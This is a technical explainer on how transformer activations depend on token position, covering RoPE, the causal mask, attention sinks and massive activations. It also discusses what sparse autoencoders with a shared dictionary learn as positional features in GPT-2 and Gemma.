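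Whether the activations change depends on how the text moves. If the tokens stay the same but the position numbers start at 100 instead of 0, the activations should not change in a model that uses only RoPE to encode position. *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (2026) proves that RoPE's dot products depend only on the distances between tokens. The first layer therefore computes the same attention weights and passes the same vectors to the second layer, and so on through the model. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) found that shifting the positions of "The capital of France is" did not affect the output of Llama 3.

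Learned absolute embeddings do not have this property, because each position adds its own vector. In *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* (Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2022), models with such embeddings performed noticeably worse on sentences that started at a non-zero position, across several model families and sizes. The comparison excluded the effect of priming by earlier text.

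In practice, a sentence usually appears later because other text comes before it, and that text can change the sentence's activations in a RoPE model too. Suppose an attention head scores all visible tokens equally. At position 3, it gives each of the four visible tokens a weight of 1/4. Adding one token at the front moves the same word to position 4 and lowers the weights to 1/5. The dot products between the original tokens don't change, but the softmax, which turns scores into weights, now divides by a sum with one more term.

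In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) identify two sources of absolute position in RoPE models, this denominator and the influence of the token at position 0. *A Circular Argument* (2025) also questions the claim that RoPE makes a model shift-equivariant, because transformers with a causal mask can recover absolute position without position encoding.

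Gao and colleagues check for position dependence when searching for simple descriptions of SAE features. They find the shortest piece of text that still activates a feature at half its original strength or more, then insert a padding token at the front and see whether the activation changes. The padding token changes both the context and the position numbers, so either could cause a difference. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes features that inherently depend on position because they track the distance from the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which some models put before every text.

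### What a shared dictionary can lose

If activations differ between positions, a separate dictionary for each position might fit them better. Let $\theta$ stand for all of an SAE's parameters and $\ell_t(\theta)$ for its expected loss at position $t$. Then, assuming the minima exist,

$$\min_{\theta}\, \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \ell_t(\theta) \;\;\ge\;\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \min_{\theta_t}\, \ell_t(\theta_t)$$

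The left side is the loss of the best shared dictionary, and the right side is the average loss of the best separate ones. To prove the inequality, let $\theta$ minimise the left side. At each position $t$, $\ell_t(\theta)$ is at least the smallest loss possible there, and averaging over positions gives the inequality.

The two sides are equal exactly when one $\theta$ is optimal at every position. If the activations have the same distribution at all positions, all the $\ell_t$ are the same function, so a dictionary that is optimal for one position is optimal for all. Equality is also possible when the distributions differ. For example, if a TopK SAE could reconstruct every vector perfectly, its loss would be zero at every position, even if entirely different features fired at positions 5 and 500.

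Bristow and Lucey treat the minimum of a sum of convex functions as equal to the sum of their minima when they find the coefficients for several images with the atoms held fixed. This is valid because each image has its own coefficients. The parameters of a shared dictionary appear in every term, so in general the sum of the minima is only a lower bound on the minimum of the sum.

A gap can arise even in an SAE with no atoms, only the bias $b_{\text{dec}}$. Suppose the activation is always 0 at position 0 and always 2 at position 1. Separate biases give no error, while the best shared bias, 1, gives a squared error of 1 at both positions. In general, the gap for a bias alone is $\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mu_t - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2$, the part of the FVU's denominator that comes from differences between the position means. An SAE with atoms can reduce this gap by using a feature to represent the difference,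 but that feature takes up part of the sparsity budget.

The inequality is a weak argument for separate dictionaries, since the right side has $T$ times as many parameters. If a total of 24,576 atoms were split across 128 positions, each separate dictionary would get 192. A shared dictionary with the same total could contain all of these small dictionaries, so with ideal encoding, and leaving biases aside, it would do at least as well.

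The comparison also depends on whether positions share a sparsity budget. A shared SAE with an average budget of 32 features can use 20 at one position and 44 at another. Separate SAEs that must each average 32 cannot do this, so their loss may be higher.

### What sharing saves

Using a separate dictionary for each token position would produce duplicate atoms, as happens with windowed signals. For example, a feature for French text would have to be learned separately at every position where it is useful. *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* also reports duplicate atoms in fully connected image autoencoders.

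For GPT-2 small, where $d = 768$, an SAE with 24,576 features has $2 \times 768 \times 24{,}576$ encoder and decoder weights, or about 37.7 million. Training a separate SAE for each of 128 positions would raise this to about 4.8 billion, some 39 times the size of GPT-2 small. The data figures in the table are based on texts of 128 tokens and a total of 6.4 billion tokens, which Gao and colleagues use as one epoch for their ReLU SAEs.

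| | One shared SAE | 128 separate SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder weights | 37.7 million | 4.8 billion |
| Features in total | 24,576 | 3.1 million |
| Training vectors per SAE | 6.4 billion | 50 million |

Making the separate dictionaries smaller would only partly solve the data problem. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE on GPT-2 small needs to converge grows roughly as the number of features to the power 0.6. If this held down to 192 features, a dictionary 128 times smaller would need only about 18 times less data, but it would have 128 times less. So separate SAEs could do worse in practice than the shared one, even where their theoretical optimum is better.

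Comparing features across positions would also require matching them first, because an SAE's features have no inherent order, as Paulo and Belrose (2025) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Even after matching, many features have no counterpart. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on an MLP of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order but different random seeds, and only 42% of the features matched. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, 30% matched. Longer training increased the overlap, so giving each position less data would probably reduce it.

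Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report better agreement in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 that differed only in their seed, and a feature from one SAE had a close match in another about 75% of the time on average. The features that rarely reappeared also mattered less to reconstruction. Removing them had little effect, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as of the stable features.

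Both experiments compare SAEs trained on the same vectors. Separate dictionaries for positions 5 and 90 would train on different vectors, so their features might match less often. Starting them all from the same random weights might make matching easier. Paulo and Belrose suspect that this is why other researchers could match features across layers in the Gemma Scope SAEs, which all started from one seed. A shared dictionary needs no matching, because feature 7 has the same encoder and decoder directions at every position. Its meaning may still vary with position, but a researcher can check this by examining its activations at each one.

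### How one vector can represent a phrase

An atom that covers one token can still represent something longer, because attention has already added information from earlier tokens to the vectors an SAE reads from the middle of a transformer. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The SAE can use a single dictionary vector for this feature because the transformer's vector at "stop" also carries information about the word before it, whereas a CSC model of the raw tokens would need an atom that covered the whole phrase.

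*Tokenized SAEs* (2025) tried to predict which input tokens activate each feature and found that no single token activated 24% of features. Qualitatively, these features showed more interesting semantic behaviour. Similarly, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the word "phrase" appeared in the automatically written explanations of 32.0% of stable features, compared with 4.1% of unstable ones.

Attention can also reach further than a convolutional kernel, which covers a fixed number of neighbouring tokens. Gao and colleagues found a GPT-2 feature for text inside quotation marks, where the opening mark may be any number of tokens back. The causal mask blocks attention to later tokens, so a feature can detect a whole phrase only at the phrase's last token or later. Before the first attention layer, each vector contains only its own token and perhaps a position embedding, so no SAE trained there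 can find phrases.

Because attention copies context into each vector, neighbouring vectors overlap in content. *Priors in Time* found that a weighted sum of the vectors of 500 earlier tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance in a token's vector, although 500 unrelated vectors would also account for some of it. A shared SAE encodes every token separately, so if a topic remains present in the vectors for 200 tokens, its feature has to be active at each of them and use part of the sparsity budget each time.

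## How activations come to depend on position

A token's activation vector depends on its place in the context window as well as on the surrounding text, which creates a difficulty for a shared dictionary. This dependence comes from learned position embeddings, from the causal mask, and from the fact that the first token can attend only to itself. In GPT-2, the average activation changes along the whole context, while in models that use RoPE, most of the measured effect is on the first few tokens.

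### Learned position embeddings

GPT-2's position embeddings make its activations differ between positions from the start. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, measured how much of this difference later layers retain. They ran several models on 6,400 text samples and split every activation vector of a layer into four parts:

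$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}$$

Here $c$ indexes texts and $t$ indexes positions. The vector $\mu$ is the mean of all activations, $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is the mean at position $t$ minus $\mu$, and $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is the mean over text $c$ minus $\mu$. The remainder, $\mathrm{resid}_{c,t}$, contains everything specific to one token in one text, including much of the information about which word it is. In the notation of the FVU formula, $\mathrm{pos}_t = \mu_t - \bar{x}$, which is the part of the mean at position $t$ that a single $b_{\text{dec}}$ cannot reproduce.

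For example, suppose each activation is a single number, and text A has the values 1 and 5 at positions 0 and 1, while text B has 3 and 11. The overall mean is 5. The position means are 2 and 8, so the position parts are −3 and +3. The text means are 3 and 7, so the context parts are −2 and +2. For text A at position 0, the overall mean, position part and context part add up to $5 - 3 - 2 = 0$. The actual value is 1, so the remainder is 1.

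To compare models, Song and Zhong divide the largest singular value of the position parts by the largest singular value of all activations after subtracting $\mu$. The ratio compares only the strongest direction in each set, so a value of 0.84 doesn't mean that position accounts for 84% of the variance. The figures below are for web text, averaged over layers.

| Model | Position encoding | Relative size of the position part | Estimated dimensions |
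|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Learned absolute embeddings | 0.84 | 11.4 |
| BERT | Learned absolute embeddings, no causal mask | 0.78 | 12.5 |
| BLOOM | ALiBi, a penalty on attention that grows with distance | 0.30 | 10.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | RoPE | 0.14 | 9.4 |

For Llama 2, the ratio ranged from 0.07 on Wikipedia text to 0.21 on code. Song and Zhong excluded the first token from all these measurements because it distorts them, so Llama 2's low figures leave out the position where RoPE models deviate most.

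In every model, the position parts occupy only about ten dimensions, compared with 768 in GPT-2's residual stream and 4,096 in Llama 2's. They usually form a smooth curve, often a spiral, so neighbouring positions have similar means. In GPT-2, the curve is nearly perpendicular to the context parts, with a typical cosine of 0.05, whereas random directions would give about 0.1. In Llama 2, the two are further from perpendicular, with cosines of 0.19 on web text and 0.32 on Wikipedia.

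The model itself must produce at least part of the difference between position means, because Song and Zhong found the same kind of position curve when they gave BLOOM sequences of random tokens. Some of the difference could also reflect how people write, since many texts start with a title or a greeting.

Later layers must also write position into the residual stream, because the average length of GPT-2's vectors grows more than a hundredfold through the layers, and the vectors before and after the first layer are nearly perpendicular. Subtracting the slot's position embedding from a middle-layer activation would therefore not remove its position.

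*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) isolates the effect of position on the output of the first layer's MLP. It compares the output for a token with its position embedding to the output for the same token without it. The difference is the positional signal. One fixed vector per position approximates this signal well, with a median cosine similarity above 0.82 at every position and above 0.99 at the first. Including the first layer's attention and normalisation lowers the median at the first position to 0.76.

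Some attention heads also seem to add information about position to the activations. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, predict each head's output from its average behaviour for each type of token, then rank the heads by how far they deviate from the prediction. The heads that stand out include some already known for learning from context, but also positional heads. This makes sense because each average is taken over tokens of one type at all positions, so a head whose output varies with position deviates from it even if the head does not respond to context. In GPT-2, some early heads appear to encode the current position again, in different directions from the original embedding.

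BLOOM and Llama 2 add no position vector to the residual stream, but their average activations still vary with position, partly because of the causal mask.

### The causal mask

Suppose that the score of a query at position $i$ for a key at position $j$ is $f(i-j)$, a function of distance alone. Ruscio and colleagues substitute this into the softmax and obtain the attention weight

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{f(i-j)}}{Z_i}$$

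where $Z_i = e^{f(0)} + e^{f(1)} + \dots + e^{f(i)}$. Absolute position enters only through $Z_i$, which has one term for each visible token. Without the mask, every query would have the same number of terms in its denominator.

For example, let $e^{f(d)} = 2^{-d}$, so that a token's score (after the exponential) halves with each step back. Then $Z_i = 2 - 2^{-i}$, and a token's weight on itself is $1/Z_i$:

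| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on itself | 1 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.5 |

At position 10, the weight is already 0.5002, so this head behaves almost identically at all later positions. The same is true of any head for which the terms of $Z_i$ have a finite sum. If a head scores all tokens equally, $Z_i = i + 1$ grows without limit, but the relative change in its weights from one position to the next still shrinks. One more visible token halves the weights at position 1 and lowers them by only 0.2% at position 500.

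Attention weights can differ between positions without changing the average activation. The weights always sum to 1, so if all the value vectors a head averages have the same mean, its output has that mean at every position. But averaging over more tokens cancels more of the differences between their value vectors, which reduces the output's norm.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, estimate this effect with a simple model. They treat the value vectors as unit vectors that share a common component of size $\alpha$ and are otherwise unrelated. For attention weights $p_j$, the expected squared length of the output $c$ is then

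$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert c \rVert^2 = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_j p_j^2$$

At position 0, the only weight is 1, so the squared length is also 1. In the halving example with $\alpha = 0$, the expected squared length falls to 0.56, 0.43 and 0.38 at positions 1, 2 and 3, with a limit of 0.33. The effect also appears in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Without a BOS token, Peng and colleagues measured an average attention output of length 0.87 at position 0, 0.79 at position 2, 0.66 at position 8 and 0.59 at position 64. The MLP that follows is non-linear, so it can turn a difference in length into a difference in direction. Position then also affects the average activation.

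Ruscio and colleagues measured how much absolute position influences attention in trained models by fitting two regressions for each head. The baseline has a free parameter for every distance $i - j$, so it captures any pattern that depends on distance alone. The full model adds the positions $i$ and $j$ themselves. Their measure of leakage, $\Delta R^2$, is the extra share of variance that the full model explains. They used 64 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each and sampled 4,000 position pairs per head.

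Averaged over heads, the leakage was 0.014 in Llama-3.2-3B, 0.015 in Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.018 in Mistral-7B, so absolute position explains only one or two percent more of the variance. Leakage in individual heads can be much higher, up to 0.24 in Mistral. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, random tokens gave nearly the same average as natural text, which again suggests that the dependence on position comes from the architecture rather than from the way texts begin.

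The researchers then removed the causal mask from the trained models, so that every denominator had 256 terms. Each cell below shows the leakage with the mask first and without it second.

| Query position | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B | Qwen-2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.296 / 0.114 | 0.313 / 0.161 | 0.254 / 0.050 |
| 5–11 | 0.080 / 0.090 | 0.070 / 0.078 | 0.065 / 0.015 |
| 12–24 | 0.032 / 0.036 | 0.036 / 0.033 | 0.027 / 0.005 |
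| 25–49 | 0.016 / 0.018 | 0.017 / 0.016 | 0.016 / 0.003 |
| 100–199 | 0.008 / 0.005 | 0.008 / 0.002 | 0.007 / 0.001 |

With the mask in place, the leakage falls by about three quarters after the first five tokens and is small after the first 25, as the formula predicts for heads whose denominators converge. In Llama and Mistral, removing the mask reduces the leakage by roughly half or somewhat more at the first five positions, but makes almost no difference at the next 45. In Qwen, it removes most of the leakage throughout.

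Ruscio and colleagues attribute the leakage that remains without the mask to position information in the residual stream. The size of this share is uncertain. They assume that the effects of the mask and position information add up, although removing the mask changes all activations in a model that was never trained without it. Their figures also conflict. Over all heads, the remaining share is 35% in Llama, 9% in Qwen and 12% in Mistral, but their layer-by-layer averages are 62%, 21% and 66%. In Mistral, the share is about half in the first layer and rises with depth, so no weighted average of the layers could be as low as 12%.

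The measure's definition also conflicts with one of the results. The regression formula uses the scores before the softmax. In the first layer of a RoPE model, these scores cannot depend on the mask, because they are computed before any attention has taken place. Yet Mistral's first layer lost about half its leakage when the mask was removed, so the regressions may have used the attention weights instead. The concentration at early positions is therefore better supported than the division between the two sources.

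The residual stream does not seem to carry this information along a single direction. When Ruscio and colleagues removed the direction that best predicted position in Llama-3.2-1B, the average leakage fell by only 3%. Switching off the 52 heads that attend most to the first token lowered it by 8%, while switching off 52 random heads lowered it by 17%.

### The isolated first token

At position 0, the softmax has a single term, so every head gives the first token a weight of 1, whatever the score. Attention then reduces to multiplication by fixed matrices. The MLP doesn't use other tokens either, so in a RoPE model every layer's activation at position 0 is a fixed function of the first token's embedding.

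If every text starts with a BOS token, position 0 holds the same vector in every text. Ruscio and colleagues confirmed this for eight prompts in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, where the standard deviation across prompts was zero in every layer they measured. In Llama-3.2-3B, the vector's length grows from 1.1 at the embedding to about 594 at layer 5 and stays there until at least layer 20. That is about 14 times the length of a typical vector later in the text.

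Most of this length comes from a few coordinates with extreme values, which Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named massive activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest was about 2,000, while the median size was 0.2. At most four of roughly 40,000 values were massive, and they were always in coordinates 1415 and 2533.

Massive activations barely vary between texts, and the model depends on them as constants. When Mingjie Sun and colleagues replaced LLaMA2-7B's four massive activations with their averages, the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on Wikipedia text stayed at 5.47. Setting the activations to zero made perplexity infinite and reduced average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests from 69% to 37%.

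Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how the values arise. The process in Llama 2 7B has four steps:

1. The fixed linear map of the early attention layers turns the first token's vector towards a particular direction $s_\star$.
2. The MLP of the second layer multiplies two linear functions of its input. For a few output coordinates, the result is approximately $\lambda\,(s_\star^\top \tilde{h})^2$, where $\tilde{h}$ is the normalised input and $\lambda$ is a very large constant for that coordinate.
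3. The residual stream carries the resulting values through the middle layers, whose own contributions to these coordinates are typically hundreds of times smaller.
4. An MLP near the end adds values of similar size and opposite sign, which cancels the massive activations.

The square in step 2 makes the effect highly selective. If one token's normalised vector has a component along $s_\star$ ten times as large as another's, its output in these coordinates is a hundred times as large. The affected coordinates all respond to nearly the same direction, so they become massive together and in nearly fixed proportions.

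Normalisation then turns the massive activations into an attention sink. Before computing queries, keys and values, the layer divides each vector by its length and multiplies it by $\sqrt{d}$. Suppose a vector has $d = 4{,}096$ coordinates, two of which are 2,000 and 1,500, while the rest are 0.2. Its length is about 2,500. After normalisation, the two large values are about 51 and 38, and the others are 0.005. If every coordinate were 0.2, each would become 1.

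The normalised vector thus retains almost nothing of the original token beyond the massive coordinates, which are nearly constant. Its key is therefore nearly constant too, so a head can learn queries that match it in any text. According to Shangwen Sun and colleagues, the heads with sinks are those whose queries lie closer to this key than to the keys of ordinary tokens.

A sink is useful when a head has nothing relevant to add. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe a head in Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to BOS, whose value vector is the shortest in their example, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. They argue that sinks keep deep models from mixing too much information between tokens. When they removed BOS from Gemma 7B's prompt, changing one word affected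 the other tokens' vectors much more.

Sinks and massive activations are both avoidable. Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, and 46% of heads in the standard version had a sink. Giving each head a gate that could reduce its output depending on the current activation cut this to 6% without worsening perplexity. Adding a normalisation step at the end of each block instead lowered the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 but barely changed the share of heads with a sink, which was 45%. A shared dictionary for such a model would not have to reconstruct the extreme vector, though most of the sinks would remain.

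The training contexts also matter, though the evidence is mixed. In models of about 120 million parameters, Barbero and colleagues found almost no sinks after training on contexts of 128 tokens and many more with longer contexts. In the 7-billion-parameter models, the maximum context length made little difference, with sinks in 42% of heads at 256 tokens and 46% at 4,096. But when the researchers excluded roughly the first thousand positions from the training loss, the share fell to 13%. They conclude that sinks mainly help with predictions from nearby text, because attention on the first token leaves less for distant ones.

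### Delimiters and later tokens

Later tokens can also become sinks if they attend almost entirely to themselves. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that full stops and newlines do this. The embeddings of these delimiters align with the learned scaling factors in the normalisation step, so their normalised vectors are unusually long in the early layers. Several heads then attend mostly to the delimiter itself, whatever comes before it. Like the first token, the delimiter receives an almost unmixed attention output, moves towards $s_\star$ and acquires massive activations in the next MLP.

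Models differ in which tokens have massive activations. Mingjie Sun and colleagues found them only at the starting token in GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B. In LLaMA2-7B, they also occurred at the first full stop or newline. In Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-70B, they occurred at further delimiters and at some words with little meaning, such as "of".

An experiment by Li and colleagues (2026), described by Peng and colleagues, supports the isolation explanation. Blocking an intermediate token from attending to any earlier position turned it into a sink. Raising the variance of its attention output did too, but just making its vector longer did not.

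A sink also affects the activations of the tokens that attend to it. Ruscio and colleagues compared the outputs of individual heads at position 64 across different texts. In Llama-3.2-1B, the 10% of heads that attended most to the first token produced similar vectors in every text, with an average cosine similarity of 0.66. The average was 0.14 for the 10% that attended least. The heads that attend most to the first token therefore add a vector to later activations whose direction is nearly constant and whose size can vary with the attention weight.

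Qwen does not put a BOS token before the text, so the first token varies. For two heads in layer 5, the identity of this token explained 91% and 86% of the variance along the main direction of their output at position 64. The first word of a text can thus affect activations much later, even if it is unrelated to the words there. However, the sink does not appear to summarise the text. A classifier trained to identify the topic from the sink's vector did no better than chance.

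The constant vector at position 0 may also account for some of the leakage that remained without the causal mask. Replacing the BOS embedding in Llama-3.2-3B with a random token's embedding reduced this leakage by 40% at the first five positions. The test is imperfect because, without the mask, position 0 can attend to the whole text, so its activation is no longer determined by its embedding alone, as it is in the normal model.

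### Position or token?

If BOS always comes first, we cannot tell from ordinary texts whether a sink depends on position 0 or on the BOS token. Ruscio and colleagues conclude that it depends on the token. They moved BOS to position 8 and measured the average share of attention it received from later tokens, in the head where that average was highest. BOS received 92% in Llama-3.2-1B and 94% in Mistral-7B. When they instead left position 0 to a random uncommon token, with no BOS, that token received less than 5% in Llama.

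The other results are less clear. In Llama, position 0 still received 59% after BOS was moved to position 8 and an ordinary token replaced it at position 0. In Mistral, the random first token received less than 40%, but BOS had received only 27% in its usual place, so the comparison doesn't show that the random token weakened the sink.

A test by Shangwen Sun and colleagues suggests that massive activations depend on position. They placed every token in the vocabulary at position 0 in turn. In seven Llama and Qwen models, between 98.4% and 99.9% of tokens developed massive activations there, but the same tokens rarely did so later in a text. Most of the tokens that didn't develop them at position 0 were rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed since the start of training.

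Peng and colleagues show that models differ in how much the attention sink at position 0 depends on the BOS token. They measured the share of heads that give more than 30% of their attention to position 0, with and without BOS. Removing BOS lowered this share from 87% to 2% in Mistral-7B, but only from 90% to 79% in Llama-3.2-1B. From Llama's third layer onwards, the share barely changed (92% to 91%). Llama's first two layers thus create the sink at whichever token comes first.

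This result seems to contradict Ruscio and colleagues, who report less than 5% for a random first token in the same model. They don't specify the layer. If they measured one of the first two layers, where the sink depends much more on BOS, the results may be compatible.

Training with BOS partly explains the differences between models. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters with and without BOS, then tested each with and without it. The percentages are the share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention on average.

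| BOS in training | BOS in the test | Heads with a sink | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never at a fixed place | Yes | 65.10% | 2.69 |
| Never at a fixed place | No | 65.15% | 2.70 |
| Always first | Yes | 90.84% | 2.69 |
| Always first | No | 0.05% | 7.56 |

In the first row, the end-of-text marker serves as BOS. A model trained without a fixed BOS has to form its sink from whatever token comes first, so it relies on position. If every training example starts with BOS, a sink tied to that token works as well as one tied to the first position. The small models learned to rely on the token, and their predictions collapsed when it was missing.

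Llama was trained with BOS but did not come to depend on it. Peng and colleagues attribute the contrast with Mistral to Mistral's sliding-window attention, where each token attends only to a limited number of preceding tokens, so all but the early tokens lose access to BOS. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the small models came to depend on BOS even though every token could attend to it.

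In another experiment, Barbero and colleagues put BOS before every document but cut the training data into pieces of fixed length, so a piece could start in the middle of a document. They also prevented tokens from attending across document boundaries. Removing BOS then lowered the share of heads with a sink from 83% to 50%, with almost no change in the loss. In this kind of training, the model often has to process contexts that start with a token other than BOS. If Llama's training contexts were similar, that could explain why its sinks survive without BOS.

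For ordinary texts with BOS in front, a shared dictionary has to handle the same outlier at position 0 whether the attention sink depends on the BOS token or on the position. The difference matters when a context contains several documents, each with its own BOS. A model that relies on the token could then have sinks at several positions, and a correction applied only at position 0 would miss all but the first.

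## Positional features that a shared dictionary learns

A shared SAE doesn't receive the token position as input and uses the same bias everywhere, so only its atoms can make the reconstruction differ between, for example, positions 5 and 90. SAEs do learn positional features that do this, and their activations depend on the token's position and hardly at all on the text.

Positional features take up atoms in the dictionary and add to the number of active atoms on every token where they fire. An SAE can reduce one of these by increasing the other. Suppose the positional part of the activations spans 11 dimensions, roughly what Song and Zhong estimated for GPT-2. Because SAE activations cannot be negative, the SAE could use a pair of opposite atoms for each dimension. That takes only 22 atoms, but about 11 of them would be active on every token. Alternatively, it could use a separate atom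 for each of 128 positions, with only one active at a time. In a dictionary with tens of thousands of atoms, 128 is a small number, so the sparsity penalty favours the second option. If neighbouring positions have similar vectors, they can share an atom, so this option needs even fewer than 128.

### Testing every possible input in GPT-2

The input to GPT-2 small's first layer is a good place to look for positional features. Attention has not yet mixed any tokens there, so the vector for token $w$ at position $t$ is $e_w + p_t$, the token's embedding plus the position's embedding. GPT-2's 50,257 tokens at 128 positions give about 6.4 million possible vectors, few enough to run them all through an SAE. Deeper in the model, the vector also depends on all the preceding text, so there are too many cases to list.

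Joseph Bloom trained an SAE on these vectors as part of a series covering all of GPT-2 small's residual-stream layers. According to the *0-RES-JB* page on Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of SAE features, the SAE has 24,576 features and a ReLU, and uses 128-token contexts from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

At this layer, the value of feature $j$ before the ReLU splits into a token term and a position term:

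$$z_j(w,t) = w_j^\top e_w + w_j^\top p_t + b_j$$

Here $w_j$ is the feature's encoder direction and $b_j$ is its bias. The feature is positional if the first term hardly varies between tokens, and it is a token feature if the second term hardly varies between positions. The formula also allows a feature to depend on both token and position.

A simple score helps to find the positional ones. Average a feature's activation over all $V$ tokens in the vocabulary at each position, then take the highest of these averages:

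$$s_j = \max_t \; \frac{1}{V} \sum_{w} f_j(w,t)$$

A feature that fires at strength 10 on 20 tokens has an average of only 0.004, while one that fires at strength 1 on every token at positions 40 to 44 scores 1. A feature that fired equally on all tokens at all positions would also score highly, so the score alone is not enough to identify positional features. Plotting the activations against position separates the two cases.

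In Bloom's SAE, the scores fall off quickly, and only about 50 of the 24,576 features are positional. At a given position, their activations vary little from token to token. Almost no feature responds to both position and token. A typical token has a few strong features that stay active wherever it appears, plus weaker positional features that change with its position in the context.

Each positional feature is active over one short range of positions. Before the ReLU, its value rises and falls with position almost like a sine wave, and only one peak within the training context is above zero. The waves probably come from the shape of the position embeddings. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) mentions GPT-2's position embeddings as an early example of a rippled spiral, a curve along which the similarity between two vectors falls as they move apart and then partly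 recovers. An encoder direction that matches one position's embedding will therefore also match some distant ones to a lesser degree.

An invented feature shows how the ReLU produces a single bump:

$$f(t) = \max\!\Big(0,\; \cos\frac{2\pi(t-60)}{200} - 0.9\Big)$$

The cosine exceeds 0.9 only within 14 positions of its peak, so the feature is active at positions 46 to 74. The next peak is at position 260, which is never reached when training an SAE on 128-token contexts.

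The 50 or so real features cover the whole training context, about one for every 2.6 positions, but they are not evenly spread. Each of the first few positions has one or more features of its own, while later positions share features. The early features also fire more strongly. This pattern follows the embeddings, which are further apart at the start of the context. Neighbouring embeddings later in the context point in almost the same direction, so one atom can reproduce several of them with little error.

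These findings come from a few days of exploratory work on a single SAE, at the one layer where the activations are just the sum of the token and position embeddings. Attention and the MLPs mix the two afterwards, so there is no reason to expect such a clean separation deeper in the model.

### Beyond the training length

GPT-2 accepts up to 1,024 tokens, but Bloom's SAE trained on only the first 128 positions. At later positions its reconstruction error shoots up, and becomes considerably worse than the error of a random vector of similar length. To see how bad this is, write out the squared error:

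$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2 + \lVert \hat{x} \rVert^2 - 2\,x^\top\hat{x}$$

An output of zero gives a squared error of $\lVert x \rVert^2$. A random vector of the same length as $x$ is nearly perpendicular to it, so it gives about twice that error. An SAE that does worse than the random vector is therefore also worse than an output of zero.

The SAE must be adding a lot that is not in the vector, because missing atoms alone cannot explain an error this large. If it reconstructed the token and left out only the unfamiliar position embedding, the error would be roughly the squared length of that embedding.

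Some of it comes from positional features, which fire far from the positions they were trained on, as if the token were much earlier in the text. For example, the invented feature above represents positions 46 to 74 but would fire again at positions 246 to 274, where the cosine has its next peak.

Token features are stable up to the end of the training length, but they also become noisy after it, and some fire when they should be inactive. One feature that normally responds to arrows such as "->" also fires on the token "leep" late in the context. Judging by the formula for $z_j$, this probably happens because training adjusts $w_j^\top p_t + b_j$ to keep the feature off for unrelated tokens, but only at the 128 positions that occur in the data. At position 600, for example, $w_j^\top p_t$ could have any value, and if it is large enough, the feature fires on unrelated tokens.

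Fine-tuning on a small number of longer texts might correct both problems, though this is a guess and not a test result.

It is less clear how much of this applies to later layers. An SAE at the end of GPT-2, also trained on 128-token contexts, seems to keep working until about position 200, whereas the one at the first layer fails as soon as positions exceed the training length. The vectors entering the first layer are about ten times smaller than those at any later layer, so the original position embedding makes up very little of a later vector. But GPT-2's later layers write position into the residual stream again, and the position part that Song and Zhong measured is large. An unfamiliar position could therefore still disrupt a later SAE, though through vectors the model has computed rather than the original embedding.

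SAEs on Pythia, a family of models with RoPE, do not seem to fail in this way. This fits Ruscio and colleagues' finding that absolute position has little effect on attention in RoPE models after about the first 25 tokens. An SAE's inputs at position 300 would then be much like those at position 100. For current models, the failure in GPT-2 is thus mainly a warning about learned absolute embeddings and very short training contexts.

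### Features that track position in later layers

RoPE models also have features that follow position, but they look different from GPT-2's bumps. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* examines the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, which uses RoPE, and focuses on dense features, those active on more than 10% of tokens. Some track distance from the start of the context, and others track distance from the start of the paragraph or sentence.

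To find positional features, the researchers ran 5,000 contexts of 1,024 tokens through the model and projected each residual-stream vector onto the decoder direction of every dense feature. They then computed Spearman's rank correlation between each feature's projections and the token's distance from the start of the input, from the last newline and from the last full stop. This correlation is 1 if the projection always rises with distance and −1 if it always falls. For each type of distance, a group of features clearly stood out, and the researchers counted a feature as positional if the correlation was above 0.4 or below −0.4.

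Features for sentences and paragraphs are common before layer 10. Features for distance from the start of the context occur throughout the model. The paper's explanation is that a model can nearly always use positional information, for example to predict when a sentence will end, so it may keep this information in a fixed direction at every token.

The method suits features that rise or fall steadily along a text. It would miss GPT-2's bumps. A feature active only around position 500 of 1,024 rises and then falls, so its rank correlation with position is close to zero, and it would probably be active on too few tokens to count as dense. The study therefore doesn't rule out such features in Gemma's SAEs. The correlations also describe the projection rather than the activation, so a direction may track position even where the feature stays below its threshold.

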